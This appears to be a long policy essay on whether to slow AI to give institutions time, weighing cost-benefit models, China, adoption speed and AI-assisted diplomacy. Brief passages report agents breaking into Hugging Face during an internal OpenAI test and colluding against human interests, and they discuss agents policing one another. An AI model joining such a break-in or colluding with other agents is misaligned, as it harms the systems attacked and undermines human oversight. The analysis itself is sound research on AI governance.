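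The overhang is also a reason not to assume that a longer slowdown is always better. Arms control agreements often collapse. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. Plan A therefore lets AI keep improving during the deal, so that if the deal fails, the world has at least made some progress on alignment. Institutions would also have had practice with increasingly capable systems.

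### Would China agree?

A slowdown that binds only careful developers gives the others an advantage. Carlsmith worries that democratic countries may unwisely give up ground to authoritarian ones. Amodei gives a similar reason for calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable". According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei thinks the United States can take reasonable precautions because it has an advantage and can restrain China in other ways. Amodei also backs three bills on chip controls.

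China publicly favours international coordination. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation, and Xi called for coordination on safety at the November 2026 summit. Neither was an offer to slow down. The China researcher Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that national programmes such as AI Plus aim to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, education and government. In August 2025 the State Council set AI Plus targets of more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

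China might still accept a deal like Plan A, because it is behind and the deal would let its companies catch up. But Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the United States would probably reject those terms, while China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Better verification would help each country check the other's compliance, but it would not settle what terms they should agree to. Amodei's third step has the same difficulty, because he wants to negotiate with China while keeping chips from it.

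Lifland proposes that the United States go first by pausing its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons before there was a treaty is some precedent, but he gave up little by it, whereas both governments see a great deal of value in AI. A pause would also use up the American lead, an important part of what Washington has to bargain with.

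### Do the plans limit the number of agents?

The institutional case needs agents to spread more slowly, but none of the four designs limits their number.

| Design | What it limits | Who could break it | Likely effect on the number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Use of new models in AI research | Companies that mislabel models or use hidden computers | Little |
| Research cap | Computing power for AI research | Companies that hide or mislabel research | An increase |
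| Plan A | Abilities of new models | Governments with hidden chips | A very large increase |
| MIRI's agreement | Large training runs and some research | Countries outside it and secret state projects | Little, as existing models stay in use |

The research cap could make agents spread faster. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of computing power used to serve customers grows from 19% to 51%, enough to run about 2.7 times as many agents if each needs the same amount. Parrack defines pacing as slowing research "while continuing to deploy AI" and counts the extra AI workers as an advantage for the United States. Deployment goes further under Plan A, with Astral Codex Ten describing millions to billions of AIs at work by the mid-2030s. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the share of Americans in paid work under the plan at 8%.

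A limit on AI abilities would still help against self-copying agents, because slower progress in AI hacking would give defenders more time before such agents appeared. But the slowdown would do little to stop people from becoming more dependent on commercial agents in the meantime.

Plan A would make a large population of agents easier to govern, because the most capable ones would run in data centres that inspectors could enter. The AI Futures Project also advises against publishing the weights of frontier models, so fewer owners could set up agents that could not later be shut down. MIRI's agreement is weaker here because it would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and a group that size has enough memory for two copies of an open-weight model as large as Amazon Ergo.

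Governments could add a limit on agents to either plan. MIRI's inspectors would already have to distinguish chips running existing models from chips training new ones, so they could also check whether a data centre was running only registered agents. Such checks may soon be necessary for MIRI's own purpose. Scher and colleagues based their 2025 draft on stopping before AI could do much of AI research, and wrote that after that point governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. By June 2026, Anthropic was already handing much of its research to AI.

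## When is the delay worth its cost?

Even a slowdown that held would have to be worth what people gave up for it. Let one year of AI's benefits be worth 1. Suppose that without a delay there is a probability *p* of an irreversible failure that costs *L*, and that a delay of *T* years cuts this probability by a fraction *r*. The delay then pays if:

*p × r × L > T*

*L* is measured in years of benefits, so *L* = 100 means a failure destroys as much as AI would provide in a century. The table shows how large *r* must be if *p* is 10%.

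| Length of delay | *L* = 100 | *L* = 1,000 | *L* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Over 10% | Over 1% | Over 0.1% |
| 2 years | Over 20% | Over 2% | Over 0.2% |
| 5 years | Over 50% | Over 5% | Over 0.5% |
| 10 years | Never pays | Over 10% | Over 1% |

If a ten-year delay produces institutions good enough to halve the risk, its harms still outweigh its benefits at *L* = 100, but its benefits are five times its harms at *L* = 1,000.

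The value of *r* depends on whether people use the time well. Suppose a two-year delay has a 30% chance of producing an institution that would halve the risk and that governments would not otherwise have built. Then *r* is 15%, which is too low to justify the delay at *L* = 100 but more than enough at *L* = 1,000. Past delays give little basis for estimating either the chance of producing such an institution or how much it would reduce the risk.

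*L* depends on which failure people have in mind. Suppose the botnet that Amodei fears did $500 billion of damage. Stanford HAI estimates that American consumers gain $172 billion a year from generative AI, so the damage would equal about three years of those gains. A delay of more than three years would cost more than the damage it prevented, even if the attack were certain and the delay were sure to stop it. The sixth premise therefore requires a much larger loss, such as a permanent loss of control over AI or the death of a large part of humanity.

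The model also assumes that people lose all of AI's benefits during the delay. Under pacing, they would keep the AI systems they already have. If a slowdown removes only a quarter of each year's benefits, the required *r* is a quarter of the figure in the table.

### The value of keeping a choice open

So far the model treats the risk as known, but one reason to wait is that people expect to know more later. Arrow and Fisher studied this problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), for wilderness land that nobody could restore after development. They introduced quasi-option value, or option value for short, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Option value exists only if the future is uncertain, the action is irreversible and people can learn something in the meantime.

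Suppose that releasing a new kind of agent earns 1 in the first period. In the second period it has an 80% chance of earning 5 and a 20% chance of losing 10, and nobody can withdraw it once it is released. Releasing it now is worth 1 + 4 − 2 = 3 on average. If people find out during a one-period wait whether the agent is harmful, they will release it only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 80% of 5, which is 4. If they learn nothing and release it anyway, waiting is worth only 2. The option value is the difference of 2 between these two cases, and in this example it is enough to make waiting better than releasing now.

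Waiting isn't always better. If the release earned 3 in the first period, releasing now would be worth 5 and waiting would still be worth 4. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) set out a model of this form in *Quasi-Option Value* and stress that an irreversible action can still be the right one.

They also distinguish learning that requires development from learning that doesn't. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but biologists can study the medicinal uses of wild plants without anyone developing the land. If only development provides the information, the case for some development is stronger, although a few wells may be enough.

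People learn about AI agents both from internal tests and from public use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so the danger came to light without a public release. It is much harder to learn in a laboratory how far businesses will come to depend on agents, or which sales tricks customers will fail to notice.

### How fast should people adopt a risky technology?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the idea of option value to AI. In the paper's model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and if it does, some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. The harm grows with the technology's abilities. People can learn whether it is harmful only by waiting, and each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one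 is coming.

In the main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 13%, and after forty to about 3%. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, the new one should spread to the whole economy over about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

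Where the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. This is partly because the possible damage grows faster too, and partly because faster growth makes the distant future so valuable that losing a few early years matters little by comparison. For less dangerous uses, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

These delays are long largely because the model assumes the new technology is no better than the old one in year zero, so people lose nothing by waiting at that point. If it started out more than 25% better, with the other figures unchanged, the least dangerous sectors should adopt it at once. The model also works only if growth stays below the rate at which people discount the future, here 4% a year, so it cannot represent the explosive growth that some forecasters expect from AI.

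Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt a new technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to let less dangerous sectors adopt it first and make the others wait. For AI agents, this might mean freely selling agents that make bookings while holding back agents that can hack. They add that faster adoption can become the better choice if regulation prevents misuse, which is a reason to build institutions whether or not anyone slows down.

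### What if people learn only from use?

In the main model of *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that regulators discover harm only when people use the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely.

The table applies his approach to invented numbers. In each of two periods, full release earns 1 if the AI is safe and loses 2 if it is harmful. The AI has a 35% chance of being harmful. A release to half of all users and a laboratory test each have a 50% chance of exposing any harm before the second period. If no harm is found, everyone gets the AI in the second period.

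| Choice in the first period | Average gain if people can withdraw the AI | Average gain if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | +0.60 | −0.10 |
| Release to half of users | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| Wait and test in a laboratory | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

If people can withdraw the AI, releasing it to everyone is best because that is the surest way to find out whether it is harmful. If they cannot, testing is best. If tests would reveal nothing, a limited release is better than a full release or never releasing it.

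Gans expects that learning about harms in a laboratory will work for products such as drugs, but less well where the harm depends on how people respond, as with a social media algorithm. The harm from misleading sales agents also depends on how people respond. Governments can still withdraw most of these agents after release, so his model supports releasing them and watching closely. The argument for waiting is much stronger for self-copying agents, because they may be impossible to withdraw and researchers can study copying in a sealed laboratory.

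*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning from waiting. In the model, a regulator faces a company that may know more than the regulator and is more willing to take risks than society would like. The company cannot undo what it has scaled up. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator should cap how far the company may scale up at each date and revise the cap as evidence comes in. This gives society the best result the regulator can guarantee, whatever the company knows. Because the company is so willing to take risks, it stays below the cap only when it sees good reason for caution, and that caution benefits society too.

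Such a speed limit is also credible because, among policies with the same guarantee, it is the only one the regulator never has a reason to replace later. Companies therefore have less to gain by stalling in the hope of better terms.

In a short extension of their model, Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the time needed to build institutions. A dangerous technology can become safe as laws and safeguards develop, but wider use may slow this process. Speed limits are still the best policy in this version. The link between wider use and slower progress on safety resembles the third premise, but they assume it without offering evidence. They also leave open where the limits should be. In hindsight, they consider the 2023 call for a pause premature, because further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

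All these models have one planner or regulator whose rules bind everybody. If a rival country ignores the limit, people who obey it still forgo the benefits of having AI sooner, but the delay removes less of the risk. The policies recommended in the models also require a regulator to keep adjusting its rules to new evidence, which takes some of the institutional ability that a slowdown is supposed to create.

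### What would delay cost people alive today?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the strongest case that delay is harmful. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. But few people on either side of the argument about slowing AI want to give it up forever, so his calculations about timing are more relevant.

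Let *p* be the chance that launching today would kill everyone, *k* the rate at which that chance falls, *m₀* the present death rate and *m₁* the death rate after a successful launch. Bostrom's basic model gives the best delay as:

*t = (1/k) × ln[p × (m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]*

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The first three rows of the table use his death rates.

| Risk today | Falls 5% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 20% a year | Falls 50% a year |
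|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No delay | No delay | 1 month | 1.6 years |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 10%, with the actual death rate | No delay | 4.8 years | 5.5 years | 3.4 years |

The last row corrects a simplification in Bostrom's death rate. To get an average of 40 years of life left, Bostrom assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5% of the population, dies each year. The actual figure is about 0.75%, because so many people are young. Deaths become more frequent as today's population ages, so the lower figure suits delays of a few years better than delays of several decades. At the lower rate, a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting almost five years instead of not at all.

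The estimate of 62 million deaths from a year's delay also holds only if the delay postpones cures for practically every cause of death by a year. Bostrom himself doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need trials and then time to reach most of the world. A slowdown limited to the sale of agents might not delay medical research much.

One proposal is to develop the technology quickly and pause briefly between finishing it and deploying it widely. Safety researchers would learn most at that point because they could study the finished system. The pause could keep the most capable agents from spreading before institutions were ready, but would do nothing about the weaker agents that millions of people already use.

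### Should future generations count?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people alive now. He wrote in an online discussion of the paper that he would not endorse this as the right view overall. If future generations also count, extinction becomes a far greater loss, while the number of deaths caused by a few years' delay stays the same.

Carlsmith replies to Bostrom that another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk people face from other causes while they wait. For someone alive today, that other risk is the 0.75% chance of dying in an average year. For civilisation, he uses a 0.1% yearly chance of another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He therefore puts the break-even point between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, and thinks at least a few years of delay would be worthwhile by that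 standard.

These figures correspond to an *L* of about 133 for individuals and 1,000 for civilisation, so choosing between the first two columns of the break-even table partly means choosing whom to count. However, Carlsmith is considering alignment research during an ideal slowdown that everybody obeys. A new inspectorate that cannot yet punish anyone might reduce the risk more slowly than early alignment work, which might lower it by a percentage point a year.

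### Who bears each cost?

Lost growth harms each person less than death would, but it affects almost everybody. Acemoglu and Lensman's faster example adds 1.8 percentage points to yearly growth. If AI raised growth by that much, postponing it by a year would leave output about 1.8% lower in every later year for as long as the faster growth lasted. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's, that is about $540 billion a year. Part of the loss would fall on AI companies and their investors.

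| Cost | Who bears most of it |
|---|---|
| Deaths and illness that earlier AI could have prevented | Old and sick people |
| Slower growth | Workers and consumers, above all those who are poor |
| Lost sales | AI companies and their investors |
| Abuse of the power to enforce a slowdown | People and countries with little say over the enforcers |
| A catastrophe that delay could have prevented | Everyone alive, and future generations |

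Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. People in poor countries are younger on average, but still have fewer years left than people in rich countries. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours a shorter delay. This assumes that they would get the benefits, and a cure that only rich countries could afford would do little for them.

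People don't always want what is in their self-interest, though. The mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, and Bostrom's reasoning favours some haste for people of that age, but in *Full speed ahead* Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

The people who decide may delay for too long or not long enough. Bostrom warns that if they are always people who are neither very old nor very ill, they might keep postponing a launch because waiting does them little harm. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger AI risks than would be sensible for humanity as a whole. Developers also keep much of the profit from going faster, while other people share the danger.

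### The danger of powerful enforcers

One of Carlsmith's main worries about international restraint is that the leaders of an institution that can stop every serious competitor could abuse that power. No existing body can regulate the whole world as a government regulates its own companies, and he doubts that creating one would be desirable even if it greatly reduced the risk of misaligned AI. Bostrom also warns that a strong apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarian rule, and that an exemption for national security could move AI work into the military.

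The break-even model can include this danger. Suppose *p* is 10%, *r* is 20%, *L* is 1,000 and the delay lasts five years. The delay prevents an expected loss of 20 and causes a loss of 5, for a net gain of 15. A 1.5% chance that the enforcement body becomes a permanent tyranny would cancel that gain, if the tyranny were as bad as the failure the body was meant to prevent.

A larger *L* also increases the loss from tyranny, so it does not by itself justify the delay. When *L* is very large, the years of lost benefits hardly matter, and the delay is worthwhile only if it removes more catastrophic risk than it creates. In this example, the delay removes two percentage points of risk, so the enforcers must add less than two.

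The risk of other catastrophes puts a similar limit on long delays. If safe AI would prevent all of them, as Carlsmith assumes for the sake of argument, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to reduce a 10% AI risk to below about 9%, however many future generations one counts.

Slowing AI to build institutions carries a greater risk of abuse of power than slowing it to solve alignment. If alignment researchers succeeded, governments could in principle remove the controls that had enforced the slowdown. Supporters of coordination want much of that control to remain, because competition among agents would continue. A public register of agents and a clear liability rule are much less dangerous than an agency that can inspect every data centre and order any system to stop, because they give officials little power over society. Courts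 could limit such an agency's power, as could the expiring emergency orders that Perez suggests.

Letting companies run the slowdown would keep this power away from governments but create a different problem. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that each part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic, which was already leading the race. Karpf notes that bank supervisors work inside banks because governments require it. He expects companies to capture evaluators who lack that backing, as the energy company Enron captured its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

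Power could also become concentrated without a slowdown, if one company or country gained a decisive lead in AI. Carlsmith does not think it is obvious whether restraint makes this more or less likely. A company that uses its lead to take extra precautions needs no new authority, and he is comparatively optimistic about national regulation. The danger of concentrated power is greatest with the worldwide institutions that the strongest version of the second premise requires.

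### Is precaution a good enough reason?

Boudry objected to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's use of the precautionary principle because the principle tends to count the risks of a new technology and ignore the harm of going without it, which amounts to leaving *T* out of the break-even model. He blames this kind of caution for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution where fossil fuels replaced nuclear power. He also argues that the ban on Golden Rice, a crop modified to provide vitamin A, left tens of thousands of children blind or stunted. Denmark and other countries suspended AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine over fears of blood clots, although Covid caused far more clots.

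The usual reply is that catastrophic, irreversible risks are a special case. Boudry reports that even the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a persistent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts an "anti-catastrophe principle" for such risks. This fits the model, since use of a suspended vaccine can resume within weeks, while nobody can reverse a permanent loss of control of AI. Boudry grants that if the more worried experts are right, even immense benefits would not justify the risk. But he doubts that expertise in machine learning qualifies people to judge whether AI systems will develop goals of their own.

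Calling a risk catastrophic is not enough to justify delay, because opponents of nuclear power did so too. If the loss is a million years of benefits, a one-in-10,000 chance of it justifies a ten-year delay whenever *r* exceeds 10%. The same reasoning would justify delaying almost any technology if someone could describe a bad enough outcome. Supporters of delay therefore need evidence that the failure is reasonably likely and that waiting would reduce the risk.

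Boudry and his opponents both support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which is easy to justify because few people would lose anything they value. A two-year slowdown that forfeited a quarter of AI's benefits each year would also be fairly easy to justify. If the risk is 10%, institutions would have to remove more than a twentieth of it at *L* = 100, or more than a two-hundredth at *L* = 1,000. A complete ten-year halt is much harder to defend. It would be justified only if the potential loss were far greater than a century of benefits, institutions removed well over a tenth of the risk, and enforcers could be trusted with worldwide power for a decade.

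## Could institutions be built fast enough without a slowdown?

A slowdown would be unnecessary if institutions could be ready in time without one. Researchers have suggested four ways this might happen. Governments could use AI to build institutions faster. Institutions could grow alongside agents, if people adopt agents slowly enough. Agents could police one another. Or rapid AI progress could start earlier, which might limit how fast it gets.

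### Can AI help people reach agreement?

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts statements that people with opposing views can accept. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
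2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks the winners as if it were counting votes in an election.
4. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system drafts and ranks new versions.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of an AI mediator with 5,734 people. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who did at just over 56%. The groups also moved closer together. The AI wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. Deliberating on one question takes about 15 minutes.

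Participants in this experiment gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, whereas a treaty obliges its members to do things they would rather avoid. A system that looks for the most widely acceptable wording might therefore produce a weak treaty, because governments tend to object to inspections and penalties. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off when it compared ten ways of writing a joint statement on a website where AI agents debate on behalf of their users. None was best both at representing the participants and at giving a policymaker something to act on.

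Similar methods have produced agreement during a war. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that involved more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from April to July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first met separately. One of the ranking methods scored each proposal by its support in the group that liked it least, so a large group could not outvote a small one. A language model then condensed the highest-ranked proposals. The joint statements, which included demands to world leaders, won at least 84% support on each side. But the participants already worked for peace, no government had to accept the result, and there was no comparison group.

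An AI mediator did less well when people could walk away. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, asked 164 people to play a seller in an argument over a basketball jersey, with a language model as the angry buyer. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for untrained human mediators, and it reduced the sellers' negative emotions. But 47% of its disputes ended without a deal, compared with 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a real fall from 54% to 47% would have required about 800 disputes in each condition, instead of 50 to 59.

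AI can also prepare people for a discussion. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, divided 1,173 Americans into 391 groups to discuss policies such as police use of facial recognition. Some participants first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. A language model rated the quality of their discussions 0.31 standard deviations higher than that of discussions among people who had first watched an unrelated video. If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot group did better than about 62% of the video groups. The ratings did not measure whether the groups agreed.

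Very little research tests AI on diplomacy itself. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 papers, mostly by title and abstract, and found twelve that did. Seven of those used games such as Diplomacy and Civilization. Existing tests rarely measure whether an agreement lasts or whether the two sides come to trust each other. Governments may have run secret tests of their own, but there is little public evidence on how much time AI could save in negotiating a treaty.

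### Which steps can AI shorten?

AI can do some of the work at almost every stage of building an institution, but each stage also includes something that only people or governments can do.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Suggesting trade-offs and testing possible deals | Deciding what to give up |
| Drafting | Finding ambiguous clauses and conflicting duties | Getting each government to approve the text |
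| Ratification | Translating and explaining the treaty | Parliamentary votes and elections |
| Inspection | Sorting records and flagging likely breaches | Winning access to sites and installing equipment |
| Trust | Making promises easier to check | Seeing the other side keep them |

AI agents have already negotiated with one another about 120,000 times in a single competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). Governments could use such agents to explore thousands of possible treaties before their diplomats met. Letting the agents decide would save more time, but they might represent their governments badly. On Habermolt, where agents debate on behalf of users, agents that relied on what they remembered about their users gave more similar opinions than agents that had just interviewed them about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 such opinions opened with the same phrase,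 "Technical safety governance is".

The time saved depends mainly on how much of the work AI can do. If AI can speed up a fraction *f* of a process by a factor *s*, and the process normally takes *T* years, the new length is:

*T × (1 − f + f/s)*

The table applies this to a process that takes 16 years, as the Montreal Protocol did.

| Share of the process AI can speed up | Length if AI is 10 times as fast | Length if AI is instant |
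|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.4 years | 12 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 8 years |
| 75% | 5.2 years | 4 years |
| 90% | 3 years | 1.6 years |

Nobody has measured the share for treaties, but much of the delay in past treaties came from governments that did not want to accept the terms, which suggests that it is well below 90%. Better AI would not help much with the rest. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also doubt that even superintelligence would dramatically speed up new treaties and institutions. They compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world where people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Procedures can also cause delays, even in an emergency. American regulators met to consider the first Covid vaccine almost a month after its trial results, possibly because they had to give 15 days' public notice.

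AI could help most with verification, since checking records is slow, repetitive work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that good verification could make governments more willing to sign agreements. It also warns that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make cheating much harder to detect. Faster AI progress would thus give inspectors better tools but also make their job harder.

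Some agreements are also easier to reach before AI becomes very powerful. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the United States and China promising to share the benefits of superintelligence, whoever builds it first. While neither knows who will win, each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the benefits to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one country has won, it has little reason to agree to share. Governments that wait for better AI to negotiate for them could therefore miss the best time to make a deal.

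If institutions must be ready within a few years, AI assistance alone is unlikely to make a slowdown unnecessary, but it would make one more productive. If AI let officials complete some steps three times as fast, a one-year slowdown would give them the equivalent of three years for those steps. The best slowdown for this purpose would limit research on more capable models while letting governments use existing ones.

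### Is adoption slow enough for institutions to keep up?

Institutions might not need to hurry if people adopt AI slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this case in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took a long time. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

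One argument that institutions could be built fast enough without a slowdown is that new AI abilities take several steps to affect society. A company has to turn a model into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. Laws may also have to change. Better models do not remove these obstacles, so society has many chances to shape what happens. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stress that giving people access to AI is different from getting them to use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

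The 2026 figures partly support the view that adoption of agents is slow. Few businesses in the McKinsey survey were expanding their use of agents. Consumers have moved faster, but still well under 1% of the population of the United States and Canada uses Meta's Muse on any given day. Fast early growth also may not last. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months but apparently took another year to gain the next 100 million.

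Slow adoption is enough only if institutions grow as quickly as agents do. Suppose inspectors can check 20% of agents each month, about twice the share they needed in the earlier example. If the number of agents doubles every year and the inspectors' capacity doubles every two years, coverage will fall below the needed share after a little over two years. If the number of agents also doubled every two years, coverage would stay at 20%.

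Governments are slow to adopt technology too. Narayanan and Kapoor note that American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century. MacAskill and Moorhouse reported in 2025 that British and American officials working on sensitive matters could not easily use the most powerful models. The obstacles that hold back companies are often worse in government, so there is little reason to expect governments to adopt AI faster than everyone else.

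Attackers face fewer of these obstacles. Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, and Kapoor and Narayanan replied to his worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), they accept that a criminal can cause harm without first reorganising a company, and that open-weight models are only months behind the best ones.

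They conclude that governments should invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. People dealt with early computer worms by fixing software faster and paying researchers to report flaws, without restricting access to computers. Hospitals, schools and power grids could use AI to find their own weaknesses, and companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences. Limits on AI models depend on a single barrier that one technical breakthrough could remove.

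If resilience works, it weakens the second premise, because each country can strengthen its own defences without waiting for a global agreement. But it requires many agencies and companies to act together, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at organising this. They had not yet seen concrete federal action even on measures with broad support, such as audits. Resilience also does little about lawful firms whose agents mislead customers, though ordinary consumer law could help.

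Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. That concession matters more now than it did in 2025, given METR's estimate of how much AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress. Faster research shortens the time before attackers get better agents, but does not by itself make hospitals or banks adopt agents sooner.

Gradual adoption could therefore replace a slowdown for many commercial agents, as long as it stays gradual without anyone enforcing it. If governments have to limit sales to keep it gradual, that is a form of slowdown. For agents that can copy themselves or hack, resilience works better if release is delayed so that defenders can use each new model first. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves see some value in testing models before release for this reason.

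### Could AI agents police one another?

Hendrycks has suggested an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of cooperating AI agents that would watch for defectors and act together against them. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes's 1651 book, which argued that only a strong sovereign can keep people from fighting one another. If defectors usually lost, selection would begin to favour cooperation. The coalition could also grow with the number of agents, which a human inspectorate cannot easily do.

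Hendrycks worries that agents in his proposed coalition might collude instead of restraining one another, and that a coalition strong enough to defeat any defector might be too strong for people to control.

The break-in at Hugging Face gives some reason to worry about collusion, since agents joined it even when they recognised that it was wrong. It shows that agents may side with other agents against people's interests without anyone telling them to. But OpenAI had not asked these agents to police one another, so the break-in does not show that agents trained as guards would fail.

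Guards can also fail together without colluding. Suppose each guard misses 30% of breaches. If five guards make their mistakes independently, only about 0.2% of breaches will get past all five. But if one breach in ten exploits a weakness that every guard shares, at least 10% will get through, however many guards there are.

Using models from different companies may not solve this. On Habermolt, agents that users ran on other systems, presumably with a wider range of models, gave opinions as similar to one another as the website's own agents did. This suggests that a mixed group of models can be less diverse than it looks, though agents with similar opinions don't necessarily have similar blind spots. Some of the guards should probably be people or simple programs, which are unlikely to fail in the same ways as a language model.

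The coalition would also need an owner, or at least rules that its owners had agreed on. Neither China nor the United States is likely to let the other's models shut down its agents. If each country built its own Leviathan, the two coalitions might compete. Selection would then favour the more aggressive one, as in Bostrom's problem with rival states, but the coalitions would act faster than states do.

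An AI Leviathan cannot replace a coordination institution, because governments would first have to agree on its powers. But it could do much of the institution's daily work, and one company could try a small version in its own data centres without anyone else's permission. A slowdown would give people time to test the guards against agents told to cheat, ideally while people could still switch off both.

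### Would an earlier start make the peak slower?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion, and one of their suggestions for making it manageable is to start it sooner.

The idea depends on a limit to how far software can improve on a given stock of chips. Suppose there is room for three tenfold improvements. After AI takes over the research, the first would take 12 months, the second 6 and the third 3, because each improvement makes the AI researchers better. If human researchers have already found some of these improvements, fewer remain for AI to find quickly.

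| Found before AI takes over | Left for AI to find | Time AI takes to find them | Fastest tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 21 months | 3 months |
| One | 2 | 18 months | 6 months |
| Two | 1 | 12 months | 12 months |

People find the early improvements slowly, so the same total progress is spread over more time. Institutions would face a slower peak rate of change, and officials would have useful AI advisers for longer before they had to make the hardest decisions.

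The plan fails if the limit is far away. If there were room for ten improvements, AI would make the last one in about 17 hours. If people found one of the ten beforehand, the fastest would take about 34 hours, still much too quick for any government. The plan also fails if the limit keeps moving. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computing power used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and more chips would make room for further gains. Early research might also uncover new kinds of improvement instead of using up the old ones.

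Even if the mechanism works, the intelligence explosion would start sooner and proceed more slowly. That would help institutions that learn by dealing with AI as it develops, such as a safety institute that tests models, but it would hurt the chances of a treaty that has to be in force before the explosion starts.

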